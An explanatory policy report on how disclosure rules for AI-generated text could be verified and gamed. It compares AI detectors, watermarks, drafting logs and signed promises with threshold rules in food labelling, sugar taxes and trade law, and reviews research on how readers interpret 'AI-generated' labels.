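A detector is the closest thing to a laboratory test for machine-written text. The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors as they stood in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. It also had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages imitating those writers, after showing the models five real passages by each writer, and another 297 on matching topics from a basic prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

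| Result | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages from a basic prompt, missed | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| AI imitations of an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| AI imitations of scientific writing, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The overall rates average over large differences between some kinds of text. Originality.ai wrongly flagged about 10% of the human fiction but only about 1% of the blogs and scientific writing. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations, although that figure comes from only 33 passages.

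Epoch AI counted only a clear verdict of "AI" as a success. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes wrongly answered "Mixed", although a model had written every passage in full. If those answers count as successes, Pangram's rate of missed imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. "Mixed" is good enough for a rule that requires a label on any machine-written text, but under a rule that covers only fully generated text, it would wrongly exempt these passages from the label.

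A detector that flags none of 495 human passages could still have a true false positive rate as high as about 0.6%. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, scanned 1,226 passages posted on the forum LessWrong before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to fool Pangram. Pangram flagged none, which suggests a rate below about 0.25% for that kind of writing. Pangram's own figures, quoted by Ronacher (2026) in *Interpreting Pangram*, are a much lower false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000, and a 0.34% rate of missed AI text. Confirming that false positive rate would take a far bigger test than either of these.

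Not every detector is this good. Jabarian and Imas (2025) audited four detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, and Kirichenko notes that open-source systems in that audit misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an organisation first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still worked well.

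Even Pangram can give contradictory results for the same words. A reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a section of about 300 words. He reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026) that Pangram classed the section as 100% AI-written with high confidence, but classed the whole 5,000-word essay, including the section, as 100% human. When he cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classed some of them as human too. He says that no model wrote or edited any of it. A regulator that used a detector would therefore have to specify how much of a text to submit, because an accuser could otherwise keep cutting until the detector classed a piece as AI-written.

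Formatting can also affect the verdict. In Kirichenko's Russian-language tests, removing the emphasis markers without changing the wording turned confident "machine" verdicts into "human" ones, because the software then separated headings from prose differently.

### Lightly edited text and non-native writers

All of Epoch AI's passages were entirely human or entirely machine-written, so its error rates don't carry over to mixed texts. Calculating an error rate for lightly edited text first requires a rule for how to classify it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a study of detectors and academic abstracts, describes two options. If the text counts as a stand-in for AI writing, passing it is a miss, and if it counts as human work with assistance, flagging it is a false accusation.

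A model polished Text A without changing its meaning. If Pangram flagged the article, the flag would be correct under a rule that covers any use of AI, but a false positive under a rule that exempts standard editing.

Writers report AI-detection scores that seem too low and others that seem too high. African Tech Roundup's *The badge says "fully human"* describes an article that Substack's scan rated 100% human, although its writer had researched it with two AI tools and had Claude sub-edit it. Ronacher says people who use a model as a writing assistant have probably seen Pangram call their posts 100% AI when they don't feel that way about them. These are anecdotes, and neither shows how many words the model changed. The best independent figure still comes from Shan and colleagues' test, in which a small version of EditLens wrongly flagged 5% of untouched texts. That error rate is far too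 high for a regulator to act on a flag without other evidence.

People who write in a second language have good reason to worry about false positives. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors flagged an average of 61% as machine-written. Those detectors relied heavily on how predictable the wording was, and learners tend to use common words. Newer detectors such as Pangram work differently, but Kirichenko cites two studies from 2026 that still found scores varying between groups of writers.

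A small test of African writing in English was more encouraging. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports that another blogger scanned 150 articles published in the *Pan African Review* before 2024, and Pangram flagged none. With a sample that small, Pangram could still wrongly flag about 2% of such articles, and many of the contributors may have spoken English all their lives, so the test is weak evidence about people who learned it as adults. It also covers only writing that no model had edited, and second-language writers are especially likely to ask a model to correct a draft.

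### What a watermark can show

The EU's marking duty relies on a different kind of evidence, which the AI company adds while the model is writing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. When several words would fit equally well, such as "grey" or "overcast" for a cold day, a model normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick. Someone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern more often than expected by chance.

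A watermark check is less likely to falsely accuse someone because of their writing style, since it doesn't look for typical AI phrases. But a watermark needs many points where the model could have chosen a different word. Only one word is right after "2 + 2 =", so that choice can't carry a watermark, and a short text contains few choices of any kind. This is why the Code of Practice sets a 200-token minimum.

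Detection is far from certain even above that length. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of unedited psychology passages at 200 tokens, the Code's minimum length, and 95% at 400 tokens. These results used a setting meant to limit false positives to 1%. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics. Rewriting and translation weaken the signal, and a complete rewrite removes it.

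Coverage is patchy too. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the Code's section for providers. Anthropic is watermarking its new Claude models worldwide and adding the mark to older ones, using a version of Google's existing text watermark, SynthID. OpenAI decided in October to watermark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, though businesses elsewhere that connect to its models directly can switch the feature on. An American newspaper that drafts with ChatGPT will therefore usually get unmarked text. Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

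Most readers can't check text for a watermark. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. The European Commission's Code allows this restriction for free-form text, because the results can mislead people, but only if regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers can get access. Each detector also recognises only that company's watermark. The Code's signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, and until then a fact-checker may have to try each company's detector in turn.

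The biggest limitation of watermarks for checking a disclosure threshold is that they don't measure how much of a text a machine wrote. Anthropic says a watermark can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. The Code lets companies report what proportion of a text their system generated, but doesn't require them to.

A regulator would learn little from running the detector on the three sample texts. Text C's 50 machine-written words are too few to mark. In Text A, the model's 300 changes are scattered among 700 words that it didn't choose, so the signal may be too faint to find. The signal is most likely to be found in Text B, because 600 of the model's words survive, but the person replaced 40% of the draft. If the detector did find a signal in Text A or Text B, the result would be the same for both.

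A watermark can also turn up in a text that the law doesn't require anyone to mark. The European Commission exempts translation from the marking duty, but Anthropic says every translation by Claude carries a watermark, because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to translate or clean up their press releases could leave an AI signature in them. The risk seems small for light proofreading, since Anthropic expects a few corrections to leave too little to detect.

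National authorities will have to decide whether all this is good enough. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no common benchmarks yet, so companies start by testing their own watermarks. The Code does not accept ordinary detection as a substitute. It says that methods for recognising unmarked AI content were not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the Act's requirements.

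### Drafting records and signed promises

A record of the writing process could provide information that neither a detector nor a watermark can. Grammarly's Authorship tool, for example, logs which parts of a document someone typed, which they pasted and which came from an AI tool, and it can replay the session. For Text C, such a log would show 950 words typed and 50 inserted as a single block.

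A writer can easily fool such a log, though, by reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in by hand. A log can also make honest writers look suspicious. Cable's handwritten draft, for example, would have appeared as machine text because ChatGPT typed it up. Pauses and corrections help to distinguish composing from copying, but the judgement can still be wrong.

A full log intrudes considerably on the writer's privacy. It contains every sentence the writer deleted, which for a reporter may include a confidential source's name. It shows an employer when someone worked and how slowly, and typing rhythm can help identify a person. A voluntary log that the writer keeps and shows only in a dispute is therefore much easier to defend than one that a publisher or regulator collects routinely. The Caine Prize investigation worked roughly this way, since the investigators looked at Kundizeza's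 drafts and timestamps only after somebody had raised a doubt.

Grain auditors can check invoices kept by both the seller and the buyer. For text, the matching record would be the AI company's log of what its model wrote. The Code of Practice lets companies keep such logs as an extra check but doesn't require it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using 'Fuzzy Provenance' Solutions* went further and suggested letting search engines index the output of free chatbots, so that anyone could look for an exact match. The proposal would remove personal details, but it acknowledges that the answers alone might still reveal who the user was. If users had to opt in, the people with most to hide would presumably stay out. Exact matching also fails once the writer changes the wording, so it would be least useful for mixed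 texts.

Most schemes rely on a promise, as Amazon, the Authors Guild and the US Copyright Office do. Promises cost almost nothing to collect, and they can cover borrowed ideas and outlines that leave no trace in the wording. They also give a publisher grounds to act if the promise proves false. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement on a copyright application can lead to a fine of up to $2,500, and an error the applicant knew about can undermine the registration in court. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* suggests that a watermark could become evidence in disputes about authorship. A signed promise and a technical check would then support each other.

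### How many authors disclose

Rules on AI use have a poor record when they rely only on people's word. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit to its journals. It ran the detector Pangram on tens of thousands of submissions and found AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the authors who seemed to have used AI had disclosed it. In late 2023, the association banned its peer reviewers from using AI. The share of reviews with AI text fell by about half, but then more than doubled within months.

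The disclosure rate in published papers looks even lower. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed any use of AI. Judging by the cancer journals, thousands of the others probably used AI without disclosing it, though many will have used none.

Newspapers seem no more forthcoming, since Russell and colleagues found few disclosures in the articles they read. No law required those American newspapers to disclose anything, so this isn't direct evidence of rule-breaking. The cancer journals are a better test because their authors had to answer the question.

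Some authors who don't disclose AI use may be acting honestly. An author who had a model smooth the English in an abstract may not think of the result as AI-generated, though a detector may flag it. Asking authors "Did a model rewrite any full sentences?" would cause less misunderstanding than asking about "use of AI". But it would do nothing about authors who expect disclosure to hurt their chances and don't expect anyone to check.

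### How many flags would be wrong

A regulator that did check would need to know both the detector's error rates and the *base rate*, which is the share of all texts that are over the threshold. Suppose it scans 10,000 texts with a detector that catches 90% of those over the threshold and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | If 20% are over the threshold | If 2% are over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
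| Texts over the threshold | 2,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags (90%) | 1,800 | 180 |
| Texts under the threshold | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong flags (1%) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 80 ÷ 1,880 = 4% | 98 ÷ 278 = 35% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The second column has far fewer texts that should be flagged and slightly more that should not, so more than a third of the detector's flags there are wrong.

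LessWrong has both kinds of group on one website. In Ruby's 2026 sample, Pangram flagged 74% of posts by new users but only 6% of those by established users. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, up to one in six flags on established users would be wrong, compared with up to about one in 74 on new users. A moderator would be right to take more care before accusing an established user, though Ruby's test of older posts suggests that Pangram's actual error rate on LessWrong is well below 1%.

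Small differences between detectors matter a lot when few texts are over the threshold. If 2% of a batch of 10,000 texts are over it, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.0041% would wrongly flag fewer than one text. A detector with a rate of 10%, roughly what Originality.ai had on fiction, would wrongly flag 980, and 84% of all its flags would be wrong.

A single false positive rate is too simple for mixed texts. With a 30% threshold, a text with a machine share of 29% is much more likely to be wrongly flagged than one written entirely by a person. Suppose that 500 of the 9,800 texts below the threshold are just below it, and the detector flags 30% of those. That adds 150 wrong flags to the 93 from the other 9,300 texts. In total, 243 of the detector's 423 flags would then be wrong, or 57%.

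A flag can still be a good reason to ask questions, as a suspicious honey sample is. If reviewing a writer's drafts takes two hours, one investigator would need about five months of full-time work to check all 423 flags. That may be worthwhile for a journal or a prize. A regulator responsible for millions of web pages would instead have to choose a few publishers and audit their routines, as certifiers and customs officers do.

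The food and trade systems are expensive, but someone other than the seller usually holds part of the evidence. Cheap checks on text can't reliably measure how much of it a machine wrote, and the check that comes closest depends on the writer's cooperation.

| Regime | What counts as evidence | Who checks | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic food | Fields, purchases, harvests and sales | A certifier that the business pays | Hundreds to thousands of dollars a year for each business | Ordinary goods hidden within a believable total |
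| Country of origin | Importers' declarations and factory records | Customs officers, usually after import | Five years of record-keeping, plus audits | False papers, and disputes over what counts as transformation |
| Modified DNA in food | A laboratory sample, with records behind it | Food authorities and companies | A laboratory fee for each sample | Refined food with no DNA left to find |
| AI detectors | The finished wording | Anyone with access | Under 40 cents a passage in Ruby's test | 0% to 4% of human passages flagged and 10% to 18% of AI imitations missed in Epoch AI's test, with mixed texts harder |
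| Watermarks | A pattern in the model's word choices | The AI company and approved experts | Almost nothing for each text | About 20% of 200-token passages missed by OpenAI's detector, and more after editing |
| Drafting records | Typing, pasting and earlier versions | A publisher, teacher or prize jury | Hours for each dispute, and a loss of privacy | Machine text that the writer retypes by hand |
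| Signed promises | The writer's word | Usually nobody, unless a doubt arises | Almost nothing | More than three-quarters of apparent AI users silent at the cancer journals |

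## How do producers and writers change their behaviour around a threshold?

Audits can catch a company that breaks a rule, but many producers stay within the rule and change the recipe, the product or the label to get the result they want. Economists have measured several of these responses in food and trade. There is much less evidence on text, because the EU's duty to label published text has applied only since August 2026 and New York's bill is not yet law. Most claims about how writers and publishers will respond are so far predictions.

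### Aiming at the number

Since June 2016, Chile has required warning labels on the front of packaged foods that exceed its limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for sugar and calories were 22.5 g and 350 kilocalories per 100 g. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, compared 94 breakfast cereals before and after the change. In 2016, 55 of them were over the calorie limit. By 2018, their makers had brought 13 of these within the limit, eight of them to right at it. Of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit, nine were brought within it, six of them to between 20 g and 22.5 g. Economists call this clustering of products just on the favourable side of a threshold *bunching*, and it shows that producers are aiming for the threshold.

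Cereal makers had good reason to keep their products below the labelling threshold. Among 524,000 regular Walmart customers, purchases of labelled cereals fell by 26.4% relative to unlabelled ones. The drop was about 40% for cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in calories. Sales of cereals that people already knew were high in calories recovered within about six months.

Britain's Soft Drinks Industry Levy is a tax with the same kind of threshold as a disclosure label. When it began in April 2018, companies paid 18p a litre on drinks with 5 g to 8 g of sugar per 100 ml, 24p on sweeter ones and nothing below 5 g. Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry*, tracked the drinks on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. Before the government announced the levy in 2016, 51.7% of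 the drinks it could apply to were over 5 g. By February 2019, 15.4% were, 33.8 percentage points below the earlier trend. The share of exempt fruit juices and milk drinks over 5 g fell only 7.9 points below its trend, so the levy probably caused most of the change. Many drinks ended up just under the threshold, between 4.5 g and 5 g. Companies avoided so much of the levy that it raised £240 million in its first year instead of the forecast £520 million, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025).

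Bunching mostly served the rule's purpose in both countries. The average sugar content of the Chilean cereals fell by 11.5%. Barahona and colleagues estimate that shoppers gained 70% more from the labels than they would have if companies had kept their recipes and prices the same, although this assumes that the new recipes taste as good as the old ones. A British drink that went from 10 g of sugar to 4.9 g lost half its sugar, even if its maker stopped at the first point that avoided the levy. But a maker could also save 18p a litre by cutting a drink's sugar from 5.1 g to 4.9 g, which had almost no benefit for people's teeth.

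One way to separate gaming from improvement is to ask whether the change would be worth having without a threshold. Less sugar usually is, but fewer machine-written words may not be. Suppose a law required a label on texts with a machine share of 50% or more. Text B, the machine draft that a person partly rewrote, has 600 machine-written words out of 1,000, so its writer could avoid the label by replacing another 101. Readers gain nothing if the writer swaps in synonyms, but a law meant to protect human work has achieved something if the writer replaces a borrowed argument with an original one.

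This kind of light rewriting is so far only a predicted response to labelling laws, because none of the main ones has a percentage threshold, but people already rework machine-written text to lower its score on detectors. Readers might not notice bunching just below a threshold. In interviews in Chile, shoppers didn't seem to realise that unlabelled products might be just below the limits, and readers could likewise assume that an unlabelled article was mostly human when its machine share was 49%.

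### Choosing the unit

Chile and Britain set their limits per 100 g or 100 ml, so a company can't escape them by shrinking the package. American food labels instead list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, by the serving, and show any amount below 0.5 g as zero. Someone who eats five servings of cookies, each containing 0.4 g, has eaten 2 g of trans fat from a package labelled 0 g.

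Companies can't freely choose serving sizes, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets reference amounts for each type of food. But they could cut the trans fat in a recipe from 0.6 g to 0.4 g per serving and advertise "0 g trans fat". Careful shoppers could still spot partially hydrogenated oil, the main artificial source, in the ingredient list. In 2015 the FDA decided that these oils were no longer generally recognised as safe, and companies had to phase them out.

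A threshold for text could apply to an article, a page or a whole website. Suppose a law ignored up to 50 machine-written words in each item. A news site could then publish a 1,000-word machine-written report on an election as a live blog with 20 entries of 50 words each, and label none of them.

Publishers could also lower the machine-written share by adding human-written text. Text B would fall below a 50% threshold if its writer added 201 words of unnecessary background, because 600 ÷ 1,201 is just under 50%. Both tricks are predictions, although the "Not By AI" badge already lets creators measure the share across a whole website.

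### Redesigning the product to pass a test

When a rule defines a category in words, companies can design a product to fit the definition. Customs lawyers call this tariff engineering, and it is generally legal. The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans but only 2.5% on passenger vehicles, a difference of $4,500 on a van worth $20,000. From 2009 Ford imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. Contractors removed the seats before the vans left the port.

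According to the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), Ford saved money on the seats by leaving out the headrests and some of the wires that support a passenger's back, and by using cheaper fabric than on the front seats. The seats took less than a minute to remove, and before Ford built the vans, it had already signed a contract to have all of them thrown away.

A trade court accepted Ford's arrangement in 2017. Customs normally classifies goods in the condition in which they arrive, and the vans arrived with rear seats, seat belts and child locks. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, reversed the decision. The lower duty applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the judges, who called the seats "sham rear seats", held that this wording required them to consider what Ford intended the vans for.

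The judges ruled narrowly and didn't decide the government's broader argument that the seats were a "disguise or artifice". *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs-law blog, pointed out that tariff engineering remained legal. Ford might well have won if the category had simply been "vehicles with rear seats". Ford later agreed to pay $365 million to settle allegations that it had misclassified and undervalued hundreds of thousands of vans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. The settlement did not establish that Ford was liable.

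A publisher could use a sham editorial review to claim the EU's human review exception and avoid disclosing machine-written text. One person could approve 200 articles in an eight-hour day, spending less than two and a half minutes on each. The European Commission's guidelines rule out cursory approval, but publishers don't have to document each review, and readers can't tell how thorough it was.

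New York's copyright exemption could encourage a similar trick, in which an editor rearranges a model's paragraphs and claims the new order is creative. So far, both tricks are only predictions.

### Giving up on the benefit

A rule can also be so strict that producers stop trying to meet it. A car can cross North American borders duty-free only if enough of its value comes from the region. The original trade agreement, NAFTA, required 62.5%. Its 2020 replacement, the USMCA, raises this to 75% in stages. American negotiators had reportedly asked for 85%, hoping that carmakers would buy more parts in North America.

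Head, Mayer and Melitz (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements*, argue that such rules have a *Laffer curve*. The name comes from the idea that above a certain tax rate, raising it further brings in less money. Regional content also rises at first as the requirement gets stricter, and then falls:

1. With no rule, a carmaker buys each part wherever it is cheapest. Suppose half the parts come from the region.
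2. A requirement below 50% changes nothing, because the carmaker already meets it.
3. Above 50%, the carmaker switches to regional suppliers, starting with the parts that cost least to switch. Each further switch costs more.
4. Eventually it costs more to comply than to pay the tariff, so the carmaker pays the tariff. It gets no credit for partial compliance, so it goes back to buying every part from the cheapest supplier.

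Head, Mayer and Melitz (2022), in a draft of *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, give the example of a Canadian factory that buys transmissions from Japan and buys engines in North America to meet the old rule for duty-free treatment. If the new rule also requires North American transmissions, and those are too expensive, the factory gives up on duty-free treatment and no longer has a reason to buy its engines in North America.

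The model also has a formula for the cost of complying. In a simple case where regional and foreign parts cost the same on average, the total cost of parts is:

s^1.25 + (1 − s)^1.25

Here *s* is the share of parts from the region, and a total of 1 is the cost of buying all of them there. The exponent depends on how much costs vary from part to part, and 1.25 comes from a value the researchers use in their examples. The cost is lowest, at 0.841, when *s* is 0.5. The table shows how much each requirement would add to that minimum, and what the carmaker would do if the tariff added the equivalent of 2.5%.

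| Required regional share | Added cost of complying | Cheaper choice | Resulting regional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Comply | 50% |
| 62.5% | 1.0% | Comply | 62.5% |
| 75% | 4.0% | Pay the tariff | 50% |
| 85% | 8.2% | Pay the tariff | 50% |

Early trade figures fit this pattern. In 2019, 99.4% of car imports from Mexico to the United States used the duty-free rate. By 2021, when the requirement had reached 69%, the share had fallen to 86.8%. For Mexican trucks, which otherwise face a 25% tariff, the share was still 99.8%. Carmakers seem to have given up the duty-free rate mainly where the penalty was small. But the new agreement also added requirements on wages, steel and aluminium, and core parts such as engines, so the higher percentage may not explain the whole drop.

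The effect on jobs is less certain. The published version of *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* estimates that the stricter rules reduce North American employment in the industry by about 0.5%, but the 2022 draft estimated a gain of 1.2%.

An AI label could have a similar effect if its threshold were very low. Suppose a model writes 5% of a magazine's typical article. With a threshold of 30%, the magazine has a reason to keep the machine share below that. If the law lowers the threshold to 1%, the magazine may decide it would rather carry the label than stop using the model. After that, the rule no longer discourages it from letting the model write 60%.

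A strict voluntary mark has the same weakness. Authors who lose the Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark because of a few machine-written pages can't regain it by writing the rest themselves. It is unknown whether authors would respond by using AI more.

### Labelling everything

If a label is easy to add and leaving it off is risky, companies may put it on everything. Since January 2023, American food companies have had to declare sesame as a major allergen. This is difficult for a bakery that makes both sesame and plain buns, because stray seeds can get into the plain ones. Even if the bakery cleans its equipment carefully, one mistake can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, and a voluntary "may contain sesame" notice doesn't fully protect it. If it adds a little sesame flour to the plain buns and lists it as an ingredient, it no longer has to keep sesame out of them.

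Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, searched a government database of ingredient lists for products that had changed. Between 2017 and October 2024, companies added sesame in 240 cases and removed it in 182. They made 59% of the additions and half of the removals in 2023, the year the law took effect. Nearly 70% of the additions were to breads and buns.

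These numbers are small, since more than 95% of the products that ever contained sesame had always contained it. But many of the changed products were major brands or supermarkets' own brands, so people with sesame allergies lost some widely sold breads. *Have a food allergy?*, by the campaign group CSPI, lists five companies that have publicly admitted adding sesame, including Chick-fil-A and Olive Garden. The head of the FDA said in 2023 that the agency did not support this outcome.

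Many businesses responded to California's Proposition 65 by posting warnings without changing their products or testing anything. The 1986 law requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that gives no warning may have to prove in court that the exposure was low enough to be exempt, and private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of any civil penalty. A sign costs almost nothing by comparison. Californians now see these warnings in so many places that they are easy to ignore.

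The equivalent for text would be a notice at the bottom of every page, "This site may contain AI-generated content". The R Street Institute expects some newsrooms to label everything under New York's bill, but this is only a prediction.

The AI Act requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, which probably rules out a vague notice in small print. A definite "AI-generated" label on every article would be harder to object to. A newsroom that used one could follow the bakers' example and run every story through a model, which would make all its labels accurate.

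### What each rule rewards

A percentage rule encourages small changes to texts near the threshold and has much less effect on texts further away. To fall below a 50% threshold, Text B needs 101 replacement words, while a wholly machine-written article of the same length needs 501. Publishers would probably put their effort into texts slightly over the threshold and label the rest.

A transformation test gives producers a reason to argue about its wording. The Ford case depended on the meaning of "principally designed". Under the AI Act, similar disputes could arise over what counts as a change of "style" or "intent", and a company that sells a rewriting tool has an interest in calling it a proofreader. Large companies can afford these arguments more easily than small ones. But one clear decision can settle the question for everyone else, which is an advantage over a percentage threshold,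 where each writer can separately get close to the limit.

An exception for reviewed text gives producers a reason to log reviews they haven't done. If editors check the facts, readers gain more than they would from having 101 words swapped for synonyms. But a proper half-hour check by someone who earns €40 an hour costs €20, while a false entry in a review log takes a few seconds, and a regulator who sees only the log can't tell whether the check happened.

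### How regulators can respond

With a single threshold, producers have little reason to improve once they have met it. ICAEW's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), a submission from a British accountants' body, makes this objection to the sugar levy. Several tiers can help, but the reward for reaching each one has to be large enough to matter. Under the original levy, a company saved 6p a litre by getting a drink below 8 g of sugar per 100 ml and another 18p by getting it below 5 g, so the lower threshold gave a much stronger incentive.

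Tiers are particularly useful when producers might otherwise give up on meeting a threshold. Suppose the carmaker in the table needed a 75% regional share to avoid the whole tariff, but could avoid half of it by reaching 62.5%. At 62.5%, it would pay 1.0% more for parts and the equivalent of 1.25% in tariff, for a total of about 2.25%. That is less than the full 2.5% tariff, so it would keep its regional share at 62.5%. Similarly, separate labels for "some AI text" and "mostly AI text" would give the magazine that can no longer go unlabelled a reason not to raise its AI share from 5% to 60%.

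Regulators can also move the threshold. In November 2025 the UK government decided to lower the levy's threshold to 4.5 g from January 2028, because about 11% of soft drink sales were between 4.5 g and 4.9 g. It had first proposed 4 g, and the compromise spared the 365 of 1,855 soft drink products in British supermarkets that The Grocer found contained between 4 g and 4.5 g. Drinks companies complained that the government was "moving the goalposts" after they had paid to reformulate. Chile avoided some of this problem by introducing its limits in three planned stages. Moving a threshold would help less with text, because publishers could meet each new threshold by replacing a few more words.

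An anti-avoidance clause would let a regulator disregard any step whose only real purpose was to escape the label, such as swapping in synonyms or approving articles unread. The EU's customs code similarly requires the last processing step to be economically justified. Avoidance would be hard to prove, because a writer who changes 101 words rarely leaves evidence as clear as Ford's contract to throw away the seats. The clause would work best against publishers that give their staff written instructions or targets. It would also need to protect honest writers, because a late round of edits may look suspicious even if it was meant to improve the article.

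Random audits can make false paperwork unprofitable. If a false review entry saves €20 and the regulator checks one article in 1,000, the penalty must exceed €20,000 to outweigh the saving. If it checks one in 50, a penalty just over €1,000 is enough. These figures assume that audits always detect false entries, so real penalties would have to be higher. If publishers had to record the machine-written share of each article, a regulator could also look for bunching just below the threshold. With a 50% threshold, a publisher with 300 articles between 45% and 49% and only 20 between 50% and 54% would be a good one to audit first.

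Blanket notices need a different response, because a regulator can't easily punish someone for disclosing too much. The regulator could allow the official label only on texts that need it, or require details, such as which passages a model wrote. A specific label takes some effort to write, so producers would be less tempted to put one on everything. California took a step towards specific labels in 2018, when it began requiring standard Proposition 65 warnings to name at least one chemical.

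The sesame case also suggests reducing the legal risk publishers face when they leave the label off. Bakers added sesame partly because even careful cleaning left them exposed to recalls and lawsuits. If publishers who took reasonable steps faced no penalty for an honest mistake, they would have less reason to label articles just in case.

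## What do people think the labels mean?

A publisher that labels an article as a precaution may avoid a fine, but readers still have to guess what the label means, because few will have read the law behind it. Shoppers have the same problem with food and origin labels, and researchers have spent much longer studying how they interpret those.

### Shoppers and the small print

In 2022, RTI International, a research institute, surveyed more than 4,800 consumers for the US Department of Agriculture about the "Product of USA" claim on meat. Only 16% chose the definition then in force. Another 47% thought the animal had to be born, raised and slaughtered in the United States and the meat processed there. The department later tightened the rule to match what that 47% believed, rather than trying to teach shoppers the old definition.

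The Federal Trade Commission also based its "all or virtually all" standard for "Made in USA" on what consumers take the claim to mean, but its studies from the 1990s produced less consistent results. Many people understood the words to mean that a product had hardly any foreign content. Yet most respondents to a 1995 survey accepted the label for a product described as assembled in the United States with 70% of its costs incurred there. In 1997 the agency proposed a 75% threshold, then dropped it after heavy public opposition. A survey about "human-written" text could easily produce the same split, with people saying that the words mean "no AI at all" but still accepting them on an article that a model had polished.

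Shoppers also read things into a label that it doesn't cover. In *The "Organic" Path to Obesity?* (2010), Schuldt and Schwarz asked 114 students to judge Oreo cookies. Some students read that the cookies contained organic flour and sugar, while others read about ordinary Oreos. Both groups saw the same calorie figure, but the organic group thought the cookies had fewer calories.

Few shoppers probably know the percentages. yumda's *EU Organic Label* reports a 2024 survey in which 56% of EU citizens recognised the EU's organic logo and 45% knew that it meant a product met EU organic standards. Even those who knew this may not know that the standards require 95% of a food's farm ingredients to be organic. The logo is a leaf made of stars, with no words. Researchers from three universities showed 9,500 people in seven countries either the original logo, a version with "BIO" or "ECO" inside the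 leaf, or that version with "EU-certified" added. People in every country rated both new versions as clearer. Adding a word can help people understand what kind of claim a logo makes, but they can't learn the 95% threshold from "BIO".

Opposition to genetically modified food fell by 19% in Vermont, relative to the rest of the country, after Vermont became the only state to enforce compulsory labels on such food in July 2016. Opponents of compulsory labels had long predicted that shoppers would read them as warnings. In *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes toward Genetically Engineered Food* (2018), Kolodinsky and Lusk compared attitudes in Vermont with those elsewhere, before and after the law took effect. They suggest that labels may have given people a sense of control.

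AI labels may not work the same way, because the Vermont study measured attitudes to a technology, not to the products that carried the label. Readers could become more relaxed about AI writing in general and still think less of a columnist whose article is labelled "AI-generated". The federal law also overrode Vermont's within weeks, so the study can't show what years of labelling would do.

### What readers hear in "AI-generated"

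AI labels are already fairly common. Simon reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that, on average, 24% of people in nine countries said they had seen one in the past week.

In two experiments, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

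In the second experiment, some participants received a definition of the label. Those who received no definition reacted much like those who were told that a model had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people distrust the label because they assume full automation, with no human supervision.

Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding AI transparency*, a research review they prepared for the group advising the EU's AI Office on disclosure. A generic label doesn't show whether a model lightly edited a text or wrote it from a short prompt, and people tend to assume the model wrote it. They argue that such labels may fail even to tell people how AI was involved.

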